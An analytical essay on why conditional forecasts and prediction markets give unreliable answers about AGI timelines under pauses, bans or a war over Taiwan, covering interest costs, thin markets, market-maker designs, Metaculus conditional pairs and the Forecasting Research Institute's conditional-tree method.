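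An early deadline for the condition helps because the refund comes sooner. If the pause has to begin within a year, the trader has a 95% chance of getting her money back after one year instead of four. Her expected loss of interest falls from 6.8 cents to 1.9, which is still nearly four times her expected gain. She could also try to sell her share at 50 cents long before the market settles, but she would need a buyer willing to pay that much, and he would face the same four years of lost interest.

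### Few traders, many questions

When a market has few traders, its price may reflect little more than the last person's opinion. An order that pushes the price too far in a busy market gives other people a reason to trade against it, but in a quiet market the wrong price may last for months.

In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) calls this the thin market problem. Two people can trade only if they pick the same asset at about the same time. Leaving an offer open for weeks is risky because someone may accept it after news has made it a bad deal for the person who posted it. Traders therefore gather in the few markets where they expect to find others. In Hanson's extreme case, one person knows something about an event and everyone else is aware of knowing nothing about it. Nobody will bet against the expert, so an ordinary market never reflects the expert's information.

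Conditions reduce betting further by dividing traders among separate markets. Five yes/no conditions, such as an American pause, a Chinese pause and a war over Taiwan, have 32 possible combinations. If 300 people betting on when AGI will arrive were spread evenly across a market for each combination, each market would have fewer than ten traders. In practice, most would trade in the markets for the most likely combinations, leaving the others almost empty.

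### The running-mate market on Manifold

Moving the price in a market on an unlikely condition can cost very little. In 2024, Manifold had a market on Kamala Harris's chances of winning with each possible running mate, which the columnist Matt Yglesias and others cited. One option was Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan, who had said she didn't want the job. Someone had pushed the price for Whitmer down to 38%. *How I Learned To Stop Trusting Prediction Markets and Love the Arbitrage* describes spending 140 mana, which cost 14 to 20 US cents, to raise it to 44%, Harris's overall chance of winning.

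Manifold's politics newsletter then discussed Whitmer as a viable candidate for four paragraphs and cited the price as evidence. Without the author's 140 mana, the price would have been below 40%. The author expected to get back all but about 3 mana when Harris chose somebody else, so the publicity cost less than half a cent. The author concludes in the post that conditional markets "should almost never be taken seriously", and added in a later review of the post that such cheap manipulation might be a fatal flaw in futarchy.

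One commenter on the post thought this conclusion too strong. The markets for almost all of the running mates were very likely to end in a refund, but if one market forecast border crossings under a Republican election win and another under a Democratic win, each would have about a 50% chance of a refund. The commenter expected that to add only a couple of points of noise. The formula above gives a similar result if the market is short. A 50% condition leaves a range about 2 points wide with three months to settlement, but 25 points wide with four years.

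The newsletter's writer apologized in the same discussion for citing the market, and suggested trusting conditional markets mainly when the condition has more than a 25% chance. That threshold may be good enough for an election a few months away, but for a question about AGI that settles in four years, a condition with a 25% chance still leaves a range from 30 to 70 cents.

Betting with real money doesn't solve the problem. Another commenter, who watched the large betting exchange Betfair during the 2016 US election, reported that for candidates with less than about a 10% chance of their party's nomination, the implied chances of winning the presidency if nominated were noise, anywhere from 0 to 100%. The implied chance is the price of a bet on the candidate becoming president divided by the price of a bet on their nomination, and both prices were small. If the nomination bet costs 2 cents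 and the presidency bet costs 1 cent, the implied chance is 50%, but an error of half a cent in the presidency price makes it 25% or 75%.

### Interest and loans

The most direct remedy is to pay interest on the money traders have staked. If the market paid the full 4%, the trader in the first example would keep her half-cent gain. But the rate has to be very close to what she could earn elsewhere. At 3.5% she would still give up 0.9 cents in interest over four years, which is more than her gain, so the pricing error would remain.

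Some platforms pay rewards to people who hold positions or post offers. *Unlocking Liquidity on Prediction Markets* (Flanders and Flanders, 2026) examined long-dated markets with such rewards and found that more than 80% of the money on offer was far from the current price, where it earned the reward passively. An informed trader who wanted to move the price a little would find few offers close to it.

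Flanders and Flanders, whose company is Lattica Finance, propose loans instead, with a trader's existing bets as security. But prices in these markets jump when news arrives, so a lender may have no time to sell the bets before they lose their value. In their model, the lender therefore charges between 0.63% and 40% for each loan period, which lasts at most a week. Even at the lowest rate, a trader who renewed the loan every week for four years would pay more in charges than she borrowed. Such loans might help someone with a short-term bet, but they are far too expensive for a question about AGI in the 2030s.

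### Subsidized market makers

An automated market maker is a program that always offers to trade, so nobody has to wait for a partner. In an ordinary market, one trader's profit is another's loss, so someone who trades only for profit should wonder why anybody would take the other side. An automated market maker removes that worry and gives people a reason to take part, because its sponsor accepts a small loss.

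The best-known design comes from Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. For a yes/no question, let q₁ be the number of "yes" shares sold so far and q₂ the number of "no" shares. The price of a "yes" share is

e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

where the sponsor chooses b. The larger b is, the more money it takes to move the price. Anyone who moves the probability of the eventual outcome from p to p′ receives b × (ln p′ − ln p), which is a loss if they moved it the wrong way. When the program adds up these payments, all the intermediate probabilities cancel, so the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and the last. If the market opens at 50%, the sponsor can't lose more than b × ln 2, however many people trade. With b = $100 the limit is about $69.

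There is good evidence that an automated market maker helps when there are few traders. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared Hanson's market maker with an order book, in which traders can only accept each other's offers, using more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. The automated market was more accurate, particularly on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened.

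A sponsor's subsidy does not make up for the lost interest. If the market maker's liquidity parameter, b, is $100, raising a price from 40% to 50% costs $18.20 and earns a profit of $22.30 if the outcome happens. A trader who believes the probability is 50% expects to make about $2 in an ordinary market. If the market is conditional on an event with a 5% chance, she expects to make 10 cents, while giving up $3.10 in interest on her $18.20 over four years. Doubling b would double her expected gain, but it would also double her stake and the interest she loses.

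### Combining questions and sharing stakes

Hanson's rule also suits conditional forecasts because a bet on AGI if there is a pause changes that conditional probability without changing the probability of a pause. Hanson also proved that covering every combination of a set of questions costs the sponsor no more than covering each question separately. Ten yes/no questions with b = $100 cost at most $693, and the same budget covers all 1,024 combinations of their answers. However, covering the combinations takes more computing, and in the worst case, updating so many linked prices soon becomes impractical.

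Hanson and his colleagues built two such markets with money from IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. Hanson (2013) reports in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that the first, DAGGRE, ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 questions on world events at a time and 300 users a month. Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology and was planned to have 1,000 questions and 3,000 users. Hanson explains in his post *Announcing: SciCast* that DAGGRE could calculate its prices exactly when the links between questions formed something close to a tree. Both projects had or expected only about three users per question, and fewer per combination of questions. The technology lets one person's bet on a combination count immediately, but someone still has to place that bet.

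A market that links its questions can also let people back more than one bet with the same money. If a trader bets on AGI in both the pause and no-pause branches, only one bet will stand, so a single stake could cover both. A commenter on the Manifold post suggested this for any set of mutually exclusive conditions. The trader in the first example would then give up no extra interest by correcting the pause branch if she already had 40 cents in the no-pause branch, so her half cent would be worth taking.

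The market could go further and let her stake something that has value only if there is a pause. In the version of Hanson's market without refunds, she would swap "pause and no AGI" assets for "pause and AGI" assets. She needs only "pause dollars" for this, which are worth $1 if there is a pause and nothing otherwise. If a pause has a 5% chance, they cost 5 cents each, so a stake of 40 pause cents costs her 2 real cents. Over four years she loses only 0.3 cents of interest, less than her expected gain of half a cent. The range of prices that nobody profits from correcting shrinks from 11–89 cents to 43–57 cents, the same as in an ordinary market.

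In return, the trader gives up the refund. She loses her 2 cents if there is no pause, and if pause dollars are overpriced, she can be right about AGI and still lose money on average. Someone must also sell her the pause dollars. A seller who receives 5 cents for each one has to set aside the other 95 cents in case there is a pause, so the seller's money is locked up instead of hers.

### How much money stands behind unlikely events

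Data from 2026 suggest that few people want to be that seller. *A Portfolio Underwriting AMM for Tail Liquidity in Rare-Event Prediction Markets* (Li, Chaliasos and Xu, 2026) examined offers on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, on 24 September. Of 11,038 active markets, 673 had an outcome trading between 0.5 and 5 cents and at least two weeks to run. In 159 of these, traders had posted offers worth $100,000 or more, and 10,000 shares cost only 12% more than the quoted price implied. In the other 514, the typical cost was 6.6 times the quoted price. At that ratio, 10,000 shares quoted at 2 cents each would cost $1,320 instead of $200.

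*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) found a similar pattern in 600 Polymarket markets earlier in the year. For contracts below 10 cents, the typical distance from the midpoint to the best available offer was 13% to 18% of the price, at least three times the percentage for contracts near 50 cents. More than four fifths of these markets were about cryptocurrency or sports.

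Unlikely outcomes also tend to be overpriced. Li and colleagues report that Page and Clemen found this for long-dated contracts in a study of over 500,000 trades and attributed it to the cost of tying up money. In Li and colleagues' own sample of 907 long shots on Polymarket, prices implied that about 21 would come true, and 14 did, though the gap could be chance. If pause dollars worth 5 cents were overpriced by the same proportion, they would cost about 7.5 cents, and the trader would pay 3 cents for a bet worth 2.5. The trader would then expect to lose money on the bet, so the error in the AGI price would remain.

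Li and colleagues propose backing bets on many unlikely events with one shared reserve, since the events rarely all happen. They calculate that $1 of reserve can support $55 of claims on 100 independent events with a 2% chance each. This assumes that buyers accept up to a 1% risk that the reserve runs short and pays only part of their winnings. If the events have a correlation of just 0.1, $1 supports $6 of claims. A pause, a ban and a war over Taiwan might well have common causes, so $1 of reserve for AI conditions would probably support closer to $6 of claims than $55.

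Kalshi, a rival exchange, has more markets but less money in each. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that, in three subject areas up to the end of 2025, the typical Polymarket market had about eight times the volume of the typical Kalshi market. Risk.net's *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* reports that the two exchanges have handled nearly $100 billion in trades since they opened, but that orders on financial and economic events often moved prices sharply. Astral Codex Ten complains that the industry has little reason to work on conditional and long-term questions because sports betting is so profitable.

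### Randomized decisions and the size of the stake

Randomized decision markets raise the payout on unlikely actions, but their inventors designed them to stop traders from profiting by misreporting their beliefs to change the decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers has the better forecast of finishing a project on time. The market gives developer A 60% and developer B 80%. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports this honestly, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because B's forecast was already right. If she instead raises A to 70% and pushes B below that, the manager hires A and she earns money for improving A's forecast.

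Othman and Sandholm had already proved that a scoring rule alone can't prevent this. Chen and colleagues randomize the manager's choice of action and divide each forecast's score by the probability of the action it concerns. A forecast about an action with a 5% chance therefore counts twenty times as much if the manager takes that action. The sponsor's maximum loss also grows twentyfold, from $69 to nearly $1,400 in the example with b = $100, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

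The trader's possible loss grows by the same factor, and she has to put up money to cover it. In the first example, her expected gain would rise from half a cent to 10 cents, but her stake would rise from 40 cents to $8, and she would forgo $1.36 in interest on that over four years. So although the method makes honest bets on unlikely actions the best bets, their expected gain still doesn't justify tying up the money.

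### When no money is at stake

Forecasters on a site like Metaculus don't give up interest, because forecasting on one question doesn't reduce the points available for the next, but their effort is limited. Suppose an afternoon's reading would move a forecaster from 40% to the correct figure of 50%. Under the Baseline score, that reading would earn an average of 2.9 extra points on an ordinary question. If the question depends on a condition with a 5% chance, the same reading would earn an average of 0.15.

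Commenters on the Manifold post disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that Metaculus has a milder form of the same problem, because forecasting takes time, unlikely conditions weaken the reward for accuracy, and people may still enjoy making it look as if "Metaculus thinks" something. Another replied that the problem is serious only on questions with fewer than about ten forecasters, and rarely even then. This commenter thought that people on Metaculus mostly post what they believe out of habit, whatever the score, and that a forecast they don't plan to update takes about a minute.

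A forecast can be honest and still be a guess if the forecaster gave it only a minute. Hanson expected accuracy to fall as one person has to make more estimates, and every new condition adds at least one. Metaculus' Conditional Cup asked each entrant for about 120 estimates. A forecaster with ten hours for the whole tournament would have had five minutes for each, and the scoring gave her a reason to spend most of her time on the branches most likely to count.

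## What public platforms have asked and found

Most AGI forecasts on public platforms are unconditional. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters, with a 50% chance of arrival between March 2028 and October 2036. For "weakly general" AI, which has to meet a lower standard, the median was 3 September 2027, with a 50% chance of arrival between September 2026 and November 2029.

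These dates move a lot. The median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 in October 2025, and back in 2030 a year later. Each shift was larger than the gap between the two branches of any conditional pair below, so a conditional date means little unless we know when forecasters gave it.

### Pairs about slowing AI down

Very few conditional pairs address how a pause, a ban or a war would change the date of AGI. On Metaculus, only two come close to doing so, one about a promise by AI labs and one about limits on computing power, and neither has more than 15 forecasters. No pair seems to link an AGI date to a government ban or a war. The table lists these two pairs and three others that connect AI with policy.

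| Condition | Outcome | If yes | If no | Forecasters | As of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI labs promise to constrain capabilities before 2026 | Date of AGI | 16 May 2030 | 15 April 2028 | 15 | June 2026 | Condition failed; if-yes branch annulled, the other unsettled |
| US restricts computing power before 2026 | Date AIs can develop AI software | 13 July 2028 | 10 April 2027 | 12 | June 2026 | Condition failed; if-yes branch annulled, the other unsettled |
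| A language model passes a test of autonomous replication before 2025 | A lab pauses training over a dangerous capability | 3% | 1% | 28 | July 2026 | Condition failed; if-yes branch annulled, the other resolved No |
| US bans TikTok or forces its sale | US–China AI treaty | 1% | 5% | 11 | June 2026 | Condition met; if-yes branch resolved No, the other annulled |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | US restricts computing power before 2050 | 30% | 15% | 52 | July 2025 | Unsettled |

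The condition in Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* was that three or more frontier labs, the companies with the most capable systems, issue a joint statement committing to constrain their AI's capabilities. This is weaker than a pause, because the labs could have signed the statement and carried on as before. Forecasters still put AGI 25 months later in the branch where the labs signed. In Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), 59 people forecast whether the statement would be issued, and at one point they gave it a 0.5% chance. At those odds, a forecaster who worked out the if-yes date would have had almost no chance of being scored on it.

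Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?* is the closest thing to a pair of conditional forecasts about a ban. Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* counts only restrictions on the total computing power that individuals or companies may have. Forecasters expected AI that can develop AI software to arrive 15 months later with such a law than without one.

A 15-month gap is fragile with a dozen forecasters, because a few newcomers, or a few regulars who updated one branch and forgot the other, could have produced all of it. In December 2024, one branch of the pair had a median of February 2031, and the middle half of its distribution ran from January 2027 to March 2040. Whichever branch that was, its median later moved forward by at least two and a half years, twice the final gap.

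Metaculus had a better condition in its question *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing*, which was about a halt, for safety reasons, to all training runs above a certain size before 2026. In January 2025, its 81 forecasters gave this a 4% chance, and by October the forecast had dropped to 0.1%. Nobody seems to have used it as a condition for forecasting when AGI will arrive.

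People forecast both whether governments will restrict AI and what will happen after AGI. In June 2026, 144 forecasters gave a 9% chance to a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029, and 110 gave a 5% chance to a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. Metaculus has at least 11 questions about the world five years after AGI, including whether humans will be extinct (1%, from 168 forecasters) and what share of Americans will have jobs (about 40%, from 28). These questions are conditional on AGI, and there is no forecast for the same year without it.

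Scott Alexander observed in Astral Codex Ten that the large betting exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, lack the kinds of questions behind important disagreements, such as whether selling American chips to China would help China win the AI race. He noted that some of these questions are conditional, some take many years to settle and some are hard to settle at all.

### Do the pairs agree with the ordinary forecasts?

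A pair of conditional forecasts can be checked without waiting for AGI, because the law of total probability requires the unconditional forecast to lie between the two. The same is true of median dates.

The pair of forecasts about the labs' promise fails this test. Its median date for AGI is May 2030 if the labs make the promise and April 2028 if they don't. The promise was unlikely, so the unconditional median should have been close to April 2028. In October 2025, while the labs could still have made the promise, the unconditional median was June 2033, about five years later than the forecast without the promise and three years later than the forecast with it.

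The labs made no promise before the deadline, so the question conditional on no promise now covers the same event as the ordinary question. Its median is still April 2028, while the ordinary question's is November 2030. This 31-month difference between forecasts of the same event is larger than the 25-month gap that was supposed to show the promise's effect.

The mismatch arises partly because forecasts on a conditional pair become outdated. Metaculus stops taking forecasts on both branches when the condition's question closes, although the remaining branch may not resolve for years. Meanwhile, forecasters keep updating their forecasts on the ordinary question, which stays open. But this can't explain the mismatch in October 2025, when the pair and the ordinary question were both open. The 15 people who forecast the pair either expected AGI much sooner than the 1,800 on the ordinary question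 or had not updated their forecasts for a long time.

The mismatch is smaller for the date when AIs can develop AI software. In October 2025, 627 forecasters on Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page that collects related questions, put what seems to be the same outcome at 24 April 2028. That date lies between the two conditional forecasts, but much closer to the one that assumes restrictions on computing power. This would make sense if forecasters thought such restrictions were likely, but the United States had less than three months left to impose them.

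Metaculus' *Human/Machine Intelligence Parity by 2040?* has more forecasters than any other pair in the table, and it is also inconsistent with the ordinary forecast. Forecasters put the chance of American limits on computing power before 2050 at 30% if machines match human intelligence by 2040 and at 15% if they don't. The ordinary forecast for the same limits should therefore be between 15% and 30%, but in June 2026 it was 39.9%, from 106 forecasters. The conditional and ordinary forecasts were recorded eleven months apart, so opinion may have shifted in between. Metaculus has no traders who could profit from the inconsistency, and a forecaster who notices it can only correct their own forecasts and hope others do the same.

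Even if the same 15 people all expected AGI too soon, the 25-month gap between the two branches could still fairly reflect how much they thought the promise would change the timing, as long as their error was about the same in both. But that requires each of them to have updated both branches together, and the published medians can't confirm that they did.

### Pauses, limits and treaties as outcomes

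In the other three pairs, the policy is the outcome, so they provide evidence on how strongly policy depends on AI progress, but not on what a pause would do. In Ana's example, that dependence hid nearly all of a pause's effect.

In *LLM passes ARA before 2025?*, Metaculus asked how likely a lab was to pause work on a model before January 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. Forecasters gave this a 3% chance if a large language model passed a test of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) before then, and 1% if none did. Passing meant that the model could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running there without human help. No model passed in time, and in January 2025 Metaculus resolved the question about pauses No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

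Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that a pause is three times as likely after a dangerous result as without one. News of a pause would then triple the odds that a model had passed the test. Odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance), for example, would become 1 to 3 (25%). But Metaculus displays only whole percentages, so the true chances of a pause with and without a dangerous result could be 2.5% and 1.5%, a ratio of less than two, or 3.5% and 0.5%, a ratio of seven. For an event this rare, rounding alone makes the strength of the link very uncertain.

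The pair about machines matching human intelligence has larger numbers, which can be used to calculate how likely its forecasters should consider a match after learning that the United States had limited computing power. If they give machines a 60% chance of matching humans by 2040, then 24% of possible worlds have limits: 18% with a match (0.6 × 30%) and 6% without one (0.4 × 15%). Machines therefore match humans in 75% of the worlds with limits (18 out of 24), compared with 55% of the worlds without them. Someone who mistook this gap for a causal effect would conclude that restricting computing power makes human-level AI 20 percentage points more likely.

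Dates are part of the problem, because limits imposed in 2045 could be a response to AI that arrived in 2039. By contrast, the forecasts for the pair of questions about restrictions before 2026 have advanced AI arriving later if the restrictions come. The early deadline gave governments little time to react to human-level AI, so reverse causation was less likely to hide any delay from the restrictions.

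In Metaculus' *US TikTok ban or forced sale?*, forecasters gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, or forced its sale, and a 5% chance otherwise. A common cause seems a more likely explanation for the gap than any direct effect of the ban on a treaty. A ban would be a sign of bad relations between the two countries, which would make a treaty less likely whatever happened to TikTok. The condition came true and no treaty followed, so Metaculus scored the 1% branch and annulled the other.

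A change of wording could also easily produce a four-point difference among 11 forecasters. In October 2025, forecasters on one ordinary Metaculus question gave a 16% chance that both countries would by 2030 be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Forecasters on another gave a 26% chance that such a treaty would be signed before 2030. Each question had fewer than 30 forecasters.

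### China and Taiwan

Other pairs concern the race between the United States and China. Many date from 30 May 2023, soon after Metaculus began allowing dates and amounts as outcomes.

In *Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (2023), Metaculus asked when weakly general AI would arrive if China did or did not have a frontier AI lab before 2026. The forecast still displayed has a median of 19 April 2026, and the middle half of its distribution runs from March 2025 to April 2029. It is presumably the forecast for the case where China had such a lab, because *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved Yes on 28 May 2024, when its 136 forecasters gave it an 83% chance. Metaculus won't score the date until someone announces a weakly general system, which forecasters on the unconditional question now expect in September 2027.

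Even with both dates, a reader could not infer from this pair that a Chinese lab speeds up AI. Competition from China might push American companies to move faster. But a Chinese company is also more likely to reach the frontier if AI is advancing quickly everywhere or if methods are easy to copy, and either condition would itself bring AGI sooner.

Metaculus' *Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* (2023) links an invasion by 2030 to the ratio of US to Chinese significant machine-learning systems produced that year. The displayed median is 3.07, with quartiles of 2.64 and 3.58. The forecast isn't labeled as assuming an invasion or no invasion, and one of the two alone can't show what an invasion would change. The ratio would also be a poor guide to AGI dates, because it would stay the same if a war halved both countries' output.

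Forecasters have considered a war over Taiwan in many other ways. Metaculus' *The Taiwan Tinderbox* (2024) is a series of questions on tension between the United States and China, nuclear risk and the supply of AI chips. Nuclear security experts and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, helped develop the questions. In one of its pairs of conditional questions, Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, 19 forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 10% if China renounces force and 41% if it doesn't.

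Most forecasts conditional on an invasion of Taiwan are about Taiwan itself. In one pair, ten forecasters gave a 70% chance that China would control half of Taiwan by 2050 if it invaded and 11% if it did not. In Metaculus' *Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, four forecasters put Taiwan's stock index at 16,600 at the end of 2026 after an invasion, 37% lower than the 26,500 they forecast without one. Metaculus annulled the forecast for an invasion because none happened. Damage to chip factories would lower Taiwanese share prices, so the gap is some evidence that forecasters expect a war to disrupt the supply of chips, but it doesn't show how much later AGI would arrive.

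Manifold's market *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030, what will FLOP/s per dollar* comes closer. Traders bet on how much computing speed a dollar spent on leading AI chips will buy ten years after an invasion, compared with before it. Five traders put the chance that a dollar would buy less than before at 19%, and the chance that it would buy more than eight times as much at 29%. There is no matching market for a decade without an invasion, so these forecasts don't show the effect of a war. Eightfold growth could mean that the war slowed progress, if chips would otherwise have improved sixteenfold, or sped it up, if they would only have doubled. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of questions that researchers wanted forecasters to answer, includes a similar question.

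### The Manifold market on war and AI timelines

One Manifold market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, is directly about whether a war would bring AGI closer. Its creator wanted to know whether the damage to the global chip industry would be larger than the boost from military research. In December 2025 it had 15 traders and a price of 18%, so they thought a war was unlikely to shorten timelines. By comparison, Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* had 938 traders and a price of 32% in May 2026.

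The market covers only the case in which war happens, and resolves N/A otherwise. If war comes before Metaculus settles its AGI question, the creator will use the Metaculus date to decide the result. If it comes later, the creator will find some other measure. In effect this is a bet on a future event study comparing forecasters' beliefs just before the war with their beliefs just after it.

That design has an advantage over a conditional pair. Both dates come from the same world a short time apart, so differences already known before the war can't cause the change. Forecasters could still learn something new about AI from the outbreak, for example if China attacked because it feared an American lead.

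The change is hard to measure because forecasters who already think a war is possible have included part of its effect in their date. Suppose they think a war would delay AGI by 24 months on average. If they gave it a 32% chance beforehand, its outbreak would move their average date by 68% of that, or about 16 months. But an invasion of Taiwan would need visible preparation. If the chance had risen to 90% by the day of the attack, the date would then move by only 2.4 months.

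The Metaculus date often moves that much anyway. Between October 2025 and October 2026 it moved 31 months earlier, or about 2.6 months per month, with no war over Taiwan. If the creator allowed forecasters a month to react to the news, ordinary AI progress could cancel the effect of the war or reverse its sign. The rules don't set a period for the comparison, but the creator has said they are open to change.

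One trader thought a war would probably be too short for military research to outweigh the trouble with chips, and another expected it to be "cataclysmic for the chip fabs". Both comments support a low price. A third objected that once a war has begun, nobody can know what would have happened without it. That is true, and the creator's rule avoids the problem by settling the market on opinions, so a trader who understands the effect of a war better than Metaculus forecasters do could be right about AGI and still lose the bet.

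The 18% also concerns only the direction of the change, so it is consistent with expecting a war to delay AGI by either five weeks or five years.

### Metaculus' key factors

Metaculus lets users attach "key factors" to a question, each with a label for its impact and a number of votes for its strength. In October 2025, the top factor on the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was a Chinese war with Taiwan before weakly general AI arrives. It had 27 votes and the label "Earlier". Read literally, the label means that a war would speed AI up, which contradicts the view of traders on Manifold.

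The other labels suggest that it should not be read literally. Factors about AI agents reliably completing chains of more than 50 steps and about long-term contracts for computing power both had the label "later", although both developments should bring AGI closer. The second most popular factor, with 22 votes, was an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, which also had the label "later".

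The labels may be reversed. An up arrow precedes the factors about agents and contracts, and a system that took "up" to mean a later date would label good news for AI as a delay. If the Taiwan label was also reversed, whoever wrote that factor meant that a war would delay AGI. This is a guess, and the wording could also mean that the 27 voters agreed only that the war would come before AGI.

Regulation hardly appears, and none of the top factors was a pause, a ban or a treaty. The closest factor combined delays in electricity connections and permits with export controls on advanced chips and memory. It was labelled "later" and had no votes, and the down arrow in front of it makes it unclear whether its author meant more delays or fewer. On the question about general AI, Metaculus displayed a factor about somebody solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people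 intend. Its author added, "I'd hope timelines are longer without this & shorter with it", which is a hope about what labs will do, not a forecast.

### The Conditional Cup

The pairs on autonomous replication and TikTok come from the Conditional Cup, a 14-month Metaculus tournament of weekly question pairs. It opened with two pairs, according to *Metaculus launches Conditional Cup*, and eventually ran about 50, somewhat fewer than planned. Metaculus announced the winners in February 2025.

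At least half of the roughly 100 branches could never be scored, and more than half if Metaculus annulled any of the conditions. Metaculus ranked the entrants but doesn't seem to have published the overall accuracy of the scored forecasts.

The two AI pairs show that a high accuracy score might be little evidence that a forecaster understood the subject. In each pair, the branch whose condition was met had a forecast of 1%, and it resolved No. A forecaster who stayed at 1% would have a Baseline score of about +98.5 on each. Someone who knew nothing about either subject and put 5% on everything would have scored +92.6. Both scores look excellent, but neither depends on whether the forecaster understood how replication tests affect pauses or how TikTok affects treaties.

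A fairer test would compare each surviving forecast with the ordinary forecast for the same outcome on the same day. If forecasters understand how the two events are connected, knowing the condition should improve their scores on average, even though nobody can check any single gap. Metaculus could run this test on its existing data, but a clear result would require many more pairs than the Cup had. Suppose every pair had branches of 30% and 15%, as in the pair on American computing limits, and every condition had an even chance. The ordinary forecast would be 22.5%. Forecasters whose conditional probabilities were exactly right would beat it by 2.4 points per pair on average, but luck would typically shift the average over 50 pairs by 3.6 points in either direction. Metaculus would need nearly 500 such pairs for the advantage to be twice the typical effect of luck.

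## Conditional trees built from expert interviews

On public forecasting platforms, the person who writes a conditional pair chooses the condition, and the platforms don't measure how much forecasters would learn about the outcome from knowing whether the condition was met. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts useful as well as accurate, tried a more systematic way to choose conditions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, its researchers asked experts which events would change their minds about a distant outcome, turned the answers into forecasting questions, and measured how much forecasters expected to learn from each question.

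*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) names its method after the diagram it produces, in which indicator events at successive dates lead to a final outcome, called the ultimate question, with a probability at each fork. The ultimate question in this study was whether AI would cause human extinction (defined as a world population below 5,000) by 2100. The results therefore concern AI's dangers rather than AGI's arrival, though researchers could build a tree for AGI dates in the same way.

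### The interviews

FRI interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. It found the experts through its funder and its own contacts, and they were unusually worried. Thirteen of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. FRI added the superforecasters to represent the view that the risk is low.

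Each interview took about an hour. The interviewer explained the method in less than ten minutes, then asked for the interviewee's forecast on the ultimate question and the main forces that might raise or lower it. Next, the interviewee brainstormed events that would raise the forecast a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030. The interviewee chose the best one, or joined several with "and" or "or", and gave a new extinction forecast assuming it happened. The interviewer added the event to a diagram on a shared screen, and they repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. People who expected AGI soon could choose earlier dates.

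On average, an event multiplied the interviewee's forecast by 1.9. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. The interviewers later regretted not asking how likely each event was, since many people proposed dramatic but unlikely events despite the 10% rule. A few interviewees, mostly older professors, wouldn't follow the format at all.

FRI's staff then wrote the forecasting questions, because few of the experts had experience writing them. One expert had imagined AI systems locking many people out of some important part of life, as a government blacklist might, followed by an inadequate response. The staff turned this into a question that would resolve as yes if any of five events happened by 2030. For example, AI systems might keep 1% of a country's population from their money for a year, or stop 5% of a democracy's adult citizens from voting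 in a national election. The question, called the lockout question below, leaves out the inadequate response.

Some events were harder to define precisely. Another expert's event was the development of an AI that can plan and understand its strategic situation, in the sense defined by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. The question is whether Carlsmith will be at least 90% confident by 2030 that such an AI exists. The full set had 75 questions, but the writers left 15 unfinished, three of them because they were too similar to others.

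### The surveys

Rating 75 questions carefully would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. FRI used their answers to choose questions for a longer survey and asked the same eight people to spend about 20 minutes on each question. That survey had 13 questions, 11 from the interviews and two popular ones from Metaculus. In a follow-up, seven of the superforecasters rated another two interview questions and another eight popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

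Eleven experts who were worried about AI also took the longer survey. They had less time, so each saw three or six of the 13 questions, chosen at random. Only four to six experts answered each question. On average, they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 16.8%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters.

For each indicator, respondents estimated the chance that it would happen and the chance of extinction if it did. FRI used the law of total probability to calculate the chance of extinction if the indicator didn't happen from these two numbers and the respondent's overall extinction forecast. The survey also checked that the answers were possible. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance overall can't give it a 10% chance after an event that is 20% likely, because extinction would then be at least 2% likely overall. Respondents often made this mistake at first and had to revise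 their answers.

### How much an answer is worth

Call the ultimate question U and the indicator C. A forecaster who learns that C has happened moves from P(U) to P(U | C). FRI measures the size of the move by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a yes/no question, the divergence of a new forecast p from an old forecast q is

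KL(p, q) = p × log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

If p is the right probability, this is how much the forecaster's expected logarithmic score improves when they switch from q to p. The value of information (VOI) of the indicator is the average improvement over its two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U))

A forecaster who is already almost certain about U can't gain much from any indicator. To compare people with very different forecasts, FRI divides the VOI by the most it could be, which is the value of learning the answer to U itself. This maximum is the entropy of U:

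H(U) = −P(U) × log₂ P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log₂(1 − P(U))

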